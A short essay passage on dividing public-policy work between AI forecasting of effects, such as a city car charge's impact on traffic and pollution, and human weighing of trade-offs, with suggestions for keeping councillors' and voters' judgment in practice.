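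Public policy involves predicting effects and deciding how to weigh them, and these tasks merit different treatment. A city considering a charge on cars needs forecasts of traffic, pollution and shop revenue. People get little feedback on such forecasts and may never have been good at them, so AI could take over much of this work if someone tracks its accuracy and the city doesn't rely on a single model. But the city must also decide how much income shopkeepers should lose for the sake of cleaner air for children. More accurate forecasts can't settle that, and the people affected have a claim to take part in the decision.

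Councillors could keep that ability in use by writing down how they would weigh the trade-offs before they see an AI's recommendation, then explaining any change of mind in public. Voters need some of the same ability to judge whether the councillors' reasons are good. Many voters get little practice at this now, so schools and local meetings might have to teach it.
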